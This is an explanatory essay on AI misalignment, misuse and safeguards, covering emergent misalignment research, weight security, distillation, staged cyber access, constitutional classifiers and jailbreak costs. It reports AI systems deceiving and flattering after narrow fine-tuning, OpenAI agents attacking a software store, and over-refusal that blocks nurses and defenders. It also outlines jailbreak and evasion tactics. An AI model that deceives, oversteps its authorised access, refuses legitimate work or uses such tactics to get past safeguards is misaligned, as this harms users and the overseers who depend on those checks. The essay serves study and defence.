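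Nobody has settled why the effect spreads. One explanation is that the original training gave the model a range of characters it can imitate, and the bad examples strengthen an unpleasant one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tests this by looking for a pattern in the model's internal activations that four unrelated kinds of bad training share. Blocking the pattern throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding it to a model that had received no bad training produced misalignment in up to 45.4 per cent of cases. This is good evidence that the pattern can cause the behaviour. However, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have supported the rival explanations with different data and models, so nobody has yet tested them against each other.

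Domingues and colleagues also doubt that a single percentage describes the problem, because the rate depends on the questions, the model that scores the answers, and the score below which an answer counts as misaligned. They tested eight open-weight models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets, with 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with nearly the same overall rate sometimes differed greatly in what they did wrong. Each combination of model and dataset was trained only once, and Schreiber and Goldstein's two runs often disagreed, so the mix of misaligned behaviours found in any one model is less certain than the general finding.

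In the original experiment, researchers chose the flawed code but did not intend the praise for dictators that followed. A criminal who wants a model to write vulnerable software could likewise get one that also deceives him. His intention explains the vulnerable code, but the deception is misalignment even from his point of view. A company that fine-tunes a model on carelessly collected examples might get a similar result without any bad intention. It could catch the fault by testing the model on subjects far from the task, and undo it by going back to an earlier copy.

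### When the developer's leaders are the danger

Suppose the head of an AI company secretly has a system trained to put his orders above the law, and uses it to seize control of the state. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* lists a takeover by a company as one route to lasting totalitarian rule. In another, an existing state uses AI for surveillance and persuasion. In a third, controls that people first accepted as protection against other dangers from AI gradually expand.

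Seizing a country has normally required the help of soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom might refuse or warn somebody. A system that could do their work would remove many of those chances to stop the plot. The intention is clearly the leader's, so Byrnes's test gives an unambiguous answer. But the company's ordinary protections do little. The system would pass reliability tests because it does as it is told, and protection against theft doesn't stop someone who already has access.

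A remedy would have to constrain the leader before he acts. The company could require several people to approve any change to the system's training or standing instructions, and let outside inspectors examine what it has been trained to do. The leader must not be able to dismiss any of these people at will. The law is a weaker protection than it looks, because a successful plotter can rewrite it to make his actions legal.

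### Obedience removes one danger and feeds the other

The obedient system in this example is perfectly aligned with its operator. The philosopher Simon Friederich has argued that this is a general problem, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung develop his argument. A misaligned AGI might take power for itself, since power is useful for almost any goal. But it would be of little use to a dictator, whose plans depend on it following his orders over many steps. A fully aligned AGI does whatever its operators want. So making AGI more obedient lowers the risk that the system takes over but raises the risk that the people who control it do.

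Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think this is a likely tendency rather than a law. The first complication they raise is "aligned to whom?", since a system may share the goals of its designers, its users or all of humanity. A system aligned to a company's board gives no weight to anyone else's interests. But if it is aligned to every being whose interests matter morally, nobody is left out, and the argument from the definition of alignment fails. Someone would still have to decide how the system should balance people's conflicting interests. Designers can also retrain a system to serve a narrower group, as the head of the company did.

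Alignment also comes in degrees. A partly aligned system might care enough about people not to overpower them, yet be too unreliable for a tyrant to use in a long campaign, which would reduce the dangers of both misalignment and misuse. In the worst case, a system could be reliable enough to carry out one catastrophic order but still unsafe when acting on its own.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also distinguish static from dynamic alignment. A statically aligned system shares the goals that people have now, and a dynamically aligned one follows those goals as they change. If a government trained a system to protect free elections and a later president wanted to abolish them, a statically aligned system would go on protecting elections, whereas one dynamically aligned to the president would help abolish them. Static alignment looks safer here, but it would be a problem if citizens had good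 reasons to reform the voting system and the AI kept defending the old rules. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave open which kind current training produces.

Even where the tradeoff is real, it doesn't follow that developers should stop working on alignment. Suppose, for illustration, that better alignment cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 10 per cent to 2 per cent but raises the chance of catastrophic misuse from 1 per cent to 4 per cent. If the two can't both happen, the chance of either falls from 11 per cent to 6 per cent. With other numbers it could rise, and nobody knows the real probabilities.

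Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that slowing the race between developers, requiring outside risk assessments and clarifying who is liable for harm would reduce the risks of both misuse and misalignment. Among technical approaches, they favour work on robustness, which keeps a system's behaviour stable under unusual or hostile inputs without giving anyone finer control over what it does. They are less sure about publishing model weights, which lets more people misuse a model but also helps independent safety research and spreads power more widely.

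### Systems that refuse

Today's commercial models are a partial exception to the claim that aligned AI does whatever its operator wants. Developers train them to be helpful and honest, but also harmless, which includes refusing dangerous requests. If a user asks for help with a poison, the model is supposed to follow the developer's values over the user's wishes. This makes the model harder to misuse, at least when it does refuse.

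Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that harmlessness training reduces the risk of misuse, but they doubt that this outweighs the ways the same training methods increase it. Those methods also make a model more helpful and honest, and so more useful to anyone who gets past its refusals. A small amount of further fine-tuning can remove the refusals, so they hardly restrain anyone who has the model's weights.

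Refusal also has drawbacks for honest users. A nurse who asks about lethal doses so she can avoid them may be refused just as a poisoner would be, and she can't overrule the model even when she is right. That is tolerable while she can ask elsewhere. It would matter much more if one company's model handled most of a country's medical or legal questions, because the developer's view of what is harmful would then have almost the force of law without anyone having voted on it.

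A system that also refused improper orders from its own developer could protect the public against the head of the company, but the same tradeoff applies. Many safety researchers want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that they don't resist when people correct them. A corrigible system is easier to repair if its values are wrong, but it is also easier to corrupt, because both involve changing it. A system that successfully resisted all changes would be safe from a corrupt leader, but any mistake in its values would be permanent.

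A reasonable compromise is a system that may decline an order but never resists being switched off or retrained. It could refuse to help with a seizure of power and still leave people free to correct it. But the head of the company could order new training to remove the refusal, so the protection would last only as long as he could not do this alone.

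## How does security keep powerful AI from people who would misuse it?

To keep a powerful model away from criminals and hostile states, a developer has to protect both the weights and the service. The weights are files, and anyone who copies them has the model. The service is the developer's own running copy, which customers use over the internet and the developer can monitor, change or switch off.

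Theft of the weights is the more serious loss because most of a commercial model's safeguards run on the developer's computers. When Anthropic caught spies using Claude in September 2025, it could study their activity and ban them. If they had stolen the weights and run Claude on their own machines, Anthropic would have had no logs or accounts to act on. The spies could also have removed the model's refusals, and later fixes to the official version would not have reached their copy. A thief still needs expensive hardware to run a large model, which probably rules out most lone criminals but not a government.

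### Guarding the weights

Model weights are slow to steal because the files are so large. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and the developer limits outgoing traffic from the machines storing them to one megabyte per second. Copying everything would take more than 11 days, which gives the developer time to notice. Replies to customers can still get through because a page of text is only a few kilobytes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists restrictions on outgoing data among its protections, along with isolated networks, monitoring for attempts to remove weights, and encryption of checkpoints, the copies that developers save during training. Encryption makes a stolen disk useless without the key. But the machines that answer customers normally have to decrypt the weights, so an attacker who controls those machines may not need the key.

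The protection needed depends on the attacker. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research institute RAND, defines five security levels (SL), each matched to a stronger class of attacker than the last. It also identifies 38 distinct ways to attack, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a testing company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

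| Level | Whom it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or look for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | The most capable state hacking services, in their ordinary operations |
| SL5 | The same services when the model is a top-priority target |

Even the top security level doesn't guarantee protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to turn that level into detailed requirements, describes it as protection that "could plausibly thwart" an operation by attackers with the infrastructure of a state and expertise years ahead of anything public.

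Developers rarely disclose which level they have reached. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described its new security measures as aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers outside government, which corresponds roughly to SL3. The security section of OpenAI's 2026 system card lists types of protection but gives no level. In a talk titled *Security*, a speaker on data-centre security said that nobody publishes these ratings and could offer only a personal estimate. Developers have a reason to keep quiet, because a precise account of their weaknesses would help a thief, but their silence means outsiders can't tell whether protection has kept pace with what the models can do.

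### Insiders, contractors and suppliers

An employee who works with the weights has already passed most of the defences against outsiders. Developers can reduce this danger by giving fewer people access, requiring a second person to approve any copying, and watching for unusual behaviour. Keeping the weights in one place also helps. *Security* reports that researchers sometimes still store weights on their laptops, but that developers will probably confine weights increasingly to data centres.

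Contractors and suppliers may also have access to the developer's systems. A supplier's engineer may have a login to the developer's network, and a supplier's software may run on machines the developer trusts. The software store that OpenAI's agents exploited in July 2026 shows how a shared component can connect machines that were meant to be separate. An outside attacker who took control of such a component could use the same connection.

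The known cases of loss are fairly mundane. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later somebody posted a copy that anyone could download. Meta had checked the applicants but could not control the files after sending them.

Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account. According to US prosecutors, he pasted the material into a note-taking program and saved it as PDFs, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Google's monitoring did not detect the confidential material in its new format. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

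The third case involved Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations since April 2026 because of its hacking ability. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a blog post, recounts that members of a Discord chat group used a contractor's access and guessed the model's web address from the naming pattern of Anthropic's other models. If that account is right, the address was too predictable and the contractor's access was too broad. The group could use the model but would not have obtained its weights this way, so Anthropic could presumably shut the group out by changing the address and the contractor's access.

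Each of these losses began with legitimate access that the company had given someone. This doesn't show that state hackers are a minor threat, because a competent intelligence service would try to leave no trace of a theft.

Ding took know-how, which is harder to guard than weights. A later RAND report points out that a developer can lock up its weights in one place, but its techniques are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. A rival that learns them can train a comparable model without stealing anything else.

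### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also use the service to train its own model. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains a weaker one to reproduce the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. American developers call it an attack when a company does it to a competitor's model without permission.

The copier never obtains the original weights and still has to pay for training, but saves much of the cost of discovering how to produce good answers. The developer can look for accounts that send huge numbers of systematic questions. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes copiers who buy records of other people's conversations. The developer is much less likely to detect these copiers because the conversations came from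 legitimate accounts.

It is unclear how much of the progress of Chinese models comes from distillation. American companies have complained to their government about it, China rejects the allegations, and Tom's Hardware describes its role in the success of DeepSeek and Kimi K3 as speculation. American companies may also borrow from Chinese models. The South China Morning Post reported that Thinking Machines, an American company, had used a Chinese model to generate some early training data.

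Distillation, which trains a new model on another model's answers, can enable misuse because the new model may not inherit the original's refusals. But someone copying a model this way has only the answers it gives, so distilling a model that refuses to write attack code transfers less of that skill.

### From a capability threshold to restricted access

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has promised stronger protection. Setting the threshold in advance is supposed to make a dangerous test result harder to explain away when a release is due.

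In OpenAI's rules, the top threshold for hacking ability is called Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. A model also qualifies if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

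GPT-6 Astra reached the public in several steps:

1. On 18 August 2026, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical. It had already paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack.
2. Experts tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It broke out of the browser to run commands on the computer underneath, and on the operating system it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control.
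3. On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model. It planned to release the model widely but to give the advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers at first.
4. On 3 September a limited set of organisations received Astra, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside programmers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).
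5. Approved defenders were to get fuller access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

The designation involved some judgement. Irregular also tested Astra, which solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Either the two sets of testers meant different things by "hardened", or Astra can beat some strong defences but not others. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, which delayed its product.

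The public version of Astra will help find and repair a flaw but refuses to write a proof of concept, a small program that shows the flaw can be exploited. Defenders use such programs to decide which flaws to fix first, but attackers can develop them into weapons. In OpenAI's tests, standard Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests for a proof of concept, and Astra with Daybreak Blue access completed 92 per cent. For simulated attacks of the kind companies commission against themselves, the figures were 7.4 and 76.9 per cent.

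A more permissive tier, Daybreak Red, is for authorised attack testing. On 5 November OpenAI introduced a specialised model for this tier. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the limits that researchers set. That training is necessary because checking customers' identities does not stop a model from attacking the wrong target on its own initiative.

Anthropic divides access by offering one model under two names. In June 2026, in collaboration with the US government, it released the model to the public as Claude Fable 5 and to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers as Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that when a Fable 5 user asks for certain kinds of help with hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, software passes the request to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. A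 student whose innocent question is rerouted still gets an answer, though from a less capable model.

On 1 September Anthropic replaced the pair with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes as two configurations of the same model. Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 is available only through Anthropic's trusted access programmes, with safeguards designed to allow work in those fields, according to Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. This division exists only in the service, so a thief who stole the weights behind Fable would also have the abilities of Mythos.

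### Who gets in, and who is left out

Several of the attackers described earlier got help from Claude by claiming to be security testers. A model can't reliably check that claim in conversation. Vetted programmes move the check to an application process, where the developer can ask for documents and refuse people who have none.

Applicants to Daybreak have to verify their identity, sign legally binding undertakings and accept monitoring, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*. Since September 2026 individual members have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that prevents anyone from logging in with only a stolen password. They may work only on systems they own or have permission to test. OpenAI may assess a large business as a whole instead of checking each employee.

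These checks work well against a banned user who returns with a new email address, but less well against a spy who has a real job at a real security company. One of the Changsha students in Anthropic's collection was interviewing for such a job. The risk of admitting someone dangerous also grows with the size of the programme. If vetting mistakenly admits one dangerous person in every thousand members, a programme with 50 members has about a 5 per cent chance of including at least one, and a programme with 5,000 has a chance above 99 per cent. OpenAI says that thousands of professionals take part in Daybreak, so it has to assume that some will misuse their access and keep monitoring accounts after approving them.

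A small programme is safer but leaves out a larger number of honest defenders. Anthropic's June expansion of Mythos access reportedly covered 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, but tbreak reported that only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at launch. A hospital in Kenya may run the same vulnerable software as one in Ohio, and so may depend on someone in America to find the flaw and publish a fix. OpenAI restricts access in places it considers high-risk, which also shuts out people there who defend ordinary businesses.

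Even some security researchers with access to Daybreak Blue have complained that its limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the refusals removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. OpenAI's figures partly support them. In a test of sensitive requests reported in *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners*, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5 per cent with its standard safeguards and only about 2 per cent through Daybreak Blue. Astra with Blue access fully completed 3.5 per cent of the requests in OpenAI's test of advanced cybersecurity work. Blue access makes a large difference to researchers who need a proof of concept but very little to those imitating an advanced attacker.

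OpenAI has tried to give more defenders access to its cyber models. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO's communications agency, the European Union's cyber agency ENISA, and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland among those with access, and Ukraine uses Daybreak to protect civilian infrastructure. In September, OpenAI also promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support for defenders of essential services (described in its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*). The training may matter as much as the access, because a small water company with no security staff can do little with access alone.

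### How long exclusion lasts

Restricting the best models protects people only until someone publishes the weights of an equally good model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones overall.

In July AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which measured how far two Chinese open-weight models trailed closed models at hacking. For each one, AISI found the closed model it matched and counted the months between their release dates. On 70 short, single-skill tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On a simulated company network, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as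 a closed model released just under seven months before it. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

The range fits the leading open model better than DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been the best of its time. The networks lacked active defenders, so the results don't show how either model would do against a well-protected company. AISI thinks its tests may slightly understate the open models' ability, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

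The time open models took to catch up in the past doesn't predict how long they will take next time. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought unusually large gains in April 2026, and AISI warned that open models might not match them as quickly as they had matched earlier gains. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, a later joint test by AISI and its US counterpart found Kimi K3 better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but still far behind the leading American models. Kimi K3 also did not refuse to help with attacks.

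The lag gives defenders time to repair their systems if they have access to the restricted model. If they wait W months for access and then take R months to make repairs, and an equally capable open model appears after L months, their systems are exposed for W + R − L months, or not at all if that number is negative.

| Months needed for repairs | Exposed, with a 7-month lag | Exposed, with a 4-month lag | Exposed, with a 4-month lag and a 2-month wait for access |
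|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 12 | 5 | 8 | 10 |

So a lag of four months is plenty for a browser that updates itself, but not for a factory that stops its machines for maintenance once a year. Each month defenders wait for approval sets them back as much as a month of slower repairs. The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that nobody steals or misuses the restricted model in the meantime and leaves out attackers who learn about a flaw from its patch.

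AI speeds up some of the work of finding and fixing software flaws. *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a system in which agents trace a flaw through the code and draft a repair, which engineers review and test before using it. CyberScoop, as relayed by The Vanguard USA, reported that GPT-6 Cyber found at least 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser and built attacks for 948 in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that the software's owners had patched all of them. TechCrunch made a weaker claim, that OpenAI had prepared patches for 948 "potential issues". Even if CyberScoop's account is right, a Linux patch protects a hospital only after someone there installs it, and that step may take the longest.

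### Protection or concentrated power?

People who favour restriction stress that publishing weights is irreversible. If someone discovers a dangerous use of a closed model, its developer can tighten the safeguards, ban the user or withdraw the model. AISI points out that releasing an open model permanently removes those options. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. Anthropic could find the worrying biological research in its September collection only because the researchers' requests went through its own computers.

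Opponents of restriction argue that it gives a few companies power over everyone else's defences. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, published a letter urging governments not to prohibit open weights. They accepted that open models carry "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need tools comparable to the attackers'. The best evidence for their view comes from Hugging Face's investigation of the attack by OpenAI's agents. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported that closed models wrongly blocked the work as an attempted exploit, so Hugging Face turned to open-weight models.

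Concentration also creates a security problem. A company that uses a vetted service to search for flaws in its network shows the provider where they are. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* notes that stolen OpenAI logs could reveal unrepaired weaknesses across all the organisations in the programme. A company that runs an open model on its own machines doesn't have to share this information with a provider.

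Both sides have money at stake, which is a reason to judge the arguments separately from the people making them. Anthropic, which did not sign the letter, sells access to closed models, while Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open ones. The Hugging Face case is weaker evidence against restriction than it seems. The safeguards wrongly shut out the investigators, who were defenders, and faster approval for such people would have solved their problem without giving criminals the same help. But during an attack, approval has to come within hours, and the developer may be in another country or, as here, may own the agents that caused the damage. Until such approval exists, defenders have good reason to keep an open model ready.

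For hacking, a delay of a few months is useful if defenders get early access, because they can repair software. The case for keeping weights closed is stronger in biology, where the equivalent of a patch may be a vaccine that takes a year to develop and distribute. AISI's figures cover only hacking, but if the lag in biology were also four months, people would be exposed for eight months before the vaccine was distributed. For a longer delay, every developer able to build such a model would have to keep its weights closed, since the protection ends for everyone once one of them publishes.

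## How well do safeguards stop harmful use by people who have access?

Keeping a model's weights secret doesn't stop a paying customer from asking it for help with a crime. Developers rely on safeguards to prevent that, and the safeguards have to block more dangerous capabilities every year. In December 2026 AISI published a test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards switched off. The model broke into a hardened imitation of a company network in every run it completed, and the median run cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, cost alone will deter hardly anyone. A well-defended company would probably be harder to break into, because no human defenders were watching the test network and a configuration error gave the model a better starting position than AISI had intended.

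Developers can use five layers of protection against harmful requests. They can remove dangerous material from the training data and train the model to refuse. Classifiers can check both the request and the answer. Staff and software can later look for suspicious patterns across accounts, and the developer can ban customers or report them to the authorities.

People who test these layers look for jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to answer despite its safeguards. They worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most of the forbidden questions in a field, because a beginner attempting a long technical project needs many correct answers in a row. A trick that works once is of little use for that.

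### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Before training a model, the developer can run a program that scores each document for dangerous content, such as detailed virology, and leave out those with high scores. Filtering happens once, so it adds nothing to the cost of answering customers. But a model that has learned little virology is a poor assistant for someone developing a vaccine, and the developer can't restore that knowledge for trusted customers without more training.

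Filtering dangerous material out of training data is better suited to preventing biological misuse than hacking. Attacking a computer network requires the same knowledge as honest programming, so a developer could hardly remove that knowledge and still sell a programming agent. A filtered model can also still use dangerous text that a user pastes in or that it finds through a web search.

Filtering training data matters most for open-weight models, because users can run a downloaded copy without classifiers or account reviews. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) presents filtering as a way to build tamper-resistant safeguards into these models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) is more cautious. The report found early evidence that filtering can remove harmful abilities and preserve harmless ones, but considered it unclear how precise and effective the technique would be in practice.

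In October 2026 AISI published its own assessment of filtering in open-weight protein models, which process protein sequences instead of ordinary text. It found filtering effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. Someone who has the missing data and knows how to train a model may therefore be able to restore the ability that filtering removed. Those requirements are a serious obstacle for a beginner but a minor one for a state laboratory. The findings may not apply to chatbots, which learn from much more varied material.

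### Training the model to refuse

In refusal training, the developer gives the model dangerous requests and rewards it for declining them, so that it also declines similar requests that were not in its training. This requires no extra computation once the model is in use. The main drawback is that the model may also refuse legitimate requests, as it did when the nurse asked about lethal doses.

Refusal training alone gives little protection against people who work to get round it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a Claude model with jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons. With only its own training as a safeguard, the model refused 14 per cent of them. It would presumably have refused a far larger share of direct requests.

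More capable models don't automatically resist attacks better. AISI compared models' scores on a hard science test with how well they withstood attacks in a public competition. The test scores explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them.

### Classifiers on requests and answers

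Sharma and colleagues added separate models that check what goes into the main model and what comes out. They built these constitutional classifiers in four steps:

1. They wrote a "constitution", a list in plain language of what is allowed and what is forbidden. Explaining school chemistry is allowed, for example, but helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is not.
2. A language model generated example requests and answers of both kinds, and software varied them by translating and rewording them.
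3. They trained one classifier on requests and another on answers, adding many harmless examples to reduce false alarms.
4. In service, one classifier scores the request. The other scores the answer as it appears, piece by piece, and the software cuts the answer off if the score passes a limit.

With the classifiers, the model refused more than 95 per cent of the jailbreak attempts. The classifiers increased the computing power needed by 23.7 per cent and raised the refusal rate in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal in every 260 requests.

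Sharma and colleagues also invited 405 people to attack an early version, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that covered ten forbidden questions. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But this version refused far more harmless requests, so it would have been a poor product. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that someone found one universal jailbreak in a bounty programme.

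*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which scores each answer together with the request that produced it, because an answer can look harmless on its own. To save computing, a probe first screens every conversation using the main model's internal activations. This adds almost no extra work, since the model computes those activations anyway. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5 per cent of conversations on to a larger classifier, and the system combined the two scores to decide whether to refuse. A false alarm from the probe therefore usually adds a little computing and doesn't lead to a refusal.

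The table compares four designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Design | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Attack queries | Refusals in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
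| One classifier for both together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is the most secure result. The improvement in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. Even if the final design were as easy to break as the one before it, testers would have had about an even chance of finding no more than one serious jailbreak in 198,000 queries. Anthropic's claim that wrong refusals fell by 87 per cent also depends on the starting point. The rate fell to 0.05 per cent from 0.38 per cent in 2025, but the version of the old design compared here had a rate of only 0.073 per cent.

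Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak that got the final design to answer all eight questions. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the design that uses both a small and a larger classifier, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

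Some jailbreaks make the model less capable, so even a successful attacker may get worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues tried two such jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4, and its score on a test of advanced science questions fell from 74 per cent to 49 per cent with one and 32 per cent with the other. They warn that attackers can probably find methods that weaken the model less.

### How much effort it takes to get through

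AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, so it compares safeguards by how long its experts take to find one. For two leading systems released six months apart, the time needed to get answers about biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. The experts broke the earlier system with a method that was already public, but had to develop a new one for the later system. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours.

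Other subjects have had much less protection. Davies (2025), an AISI researcher, reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that it took five hours to get past safeguards against biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also found open-weight models 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Safeguards against hacking had improved by 2026, when AISI needed six hours to find a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not check the final version because of a configuration problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

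FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures how much it costs to get around a model's safeguards. The research non-profit built a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques, and ran it on four models under identical conditions in July 2026. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. An attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every field tested cost $58 to develop, and one limited to hacking cost $24. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with this method would cost more than $14,000.

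These sums are the cost of searching with one toolkit, and an expert who learns from each failure could spend less. An organised gang could also easily afford $14,000. The gap between the models matters more than the exact costs, because an attacker can choose which model to use. FAR.AI expects people to try other models when one refuses them, as the bird flu researcher in Anthropic's collection did when the classifiers on Anthropic's newer models blocked the work. The less protected model may be less capable, but if it is good enough for the job, stronger safeguards on other models achieve little.

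Discovering a jailbreak can also disrupt honest customers' work. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government barred foreigners from using it, reportedly because Amazon had found a jailbreak that let the model search for software flaws. Anthropic could not tell citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. By then it had developed a new system for detecting jailbreak attempts. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* notes that Anthropic had called the jailbreak "narrow" and no more helpful to attackers than other public models. If that was right, customers lost the model for nearly three weeks over a small additional danger.

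### Finding offenders among millions of requests

Classifiers that check one conversation at a time can miss a harmful project split into innocent-looking requests. For example, a fraudster might ask for a letter in the style of a bank in one conversation, the usual reasons banks contact their customers in a second, and a web form that collects names and card numbers in a third. Honest people make each of these requests too, so someone has to look at all three together to see the fraud.

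Developers therefore also search stored conversations for patterns across a whole account, or across accounts that seem linked. The operators of the 2025 spying campaign had divided it into routine-looking jobs, but Anthropic could reconstruct it because it had records of the whole operation. Such reviews take staff time and intrude on customers' privacy. They usually happen after the model has answered, so they may come too late to prevent the first harm. They also miss an offender who spreads the work over several companies' models or runs part of it on his own computer.

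Detecting misuse is harder because offenders are rare. In an invented example, a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95 per cent of the malicious requests and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of the rest.

- True alarms: 100 × 0.95 = 95.
- False alarms: 9,999,900 × 0.001, or about 10,000.

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is genuine, even though the classifier correctly clears 99.9 per cent of harmless requests. At five minutes per alarm, a reviewer would need about 840 hours to check them all.

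A second check can reduce the number of flagged requests that people must review. Suppose a more careful classifier examines only the flagged requests, keeps 95 per cent of the true alarms and clears 99 per cent of the false ones. About 90 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain, which a reviewer could get through in two days. The second classifier needs little computing power because it processes so few requests. The improvement depends on the two classifiers making different mistakes, since a second classifier that wrongly flagged the same requests as the first would clear hardly any of them.

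An account's history helps too. With the same false-alarm rate, an honest customer who sends 100 requests has about a 0.015 per cent chance of setting off three or more alarms, if the alarms are independent. Someone who sends ten malicious requests will almost certainly set off at least three. But in practice, false alarms cluster on the same people. A toxicologist may set off several every day, so a reviewer still has to find out who the customer is.

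An account's history also matters because attackers can try again. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of getting past the classifier, 14 independent attempts have about an even chance of at least one success. Blocking alone would only delay a persistent attacker, but each failed attempt gives the developer a chance to notice the account.

### Bans and reports

Once reviewers are confident that a customer is dangerous, they can close the account. Without identity checks, the customer may come back under another name, and a ban by one company does not stop him from using another's model. Reporting him to the authorities can do more, because the police can search a house or warn a victim. According to the Center for AI Safety, the US commerce secretary reportedly wrote to Anthropic that the company had agreed to notify the government of malicious activity.

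Mistakes are more serious at this stage. If a classifier wrongly blocks a chemist's question, she loses a few minutes, but a wrongful ban could take away a tool she needs for work, and a wrongful report could bring the police to her door. In the invented example, the developer could reasonably block every flagged answer automatically, but reporting 10,000 innocent people to catch 95 offenders would be reckless.

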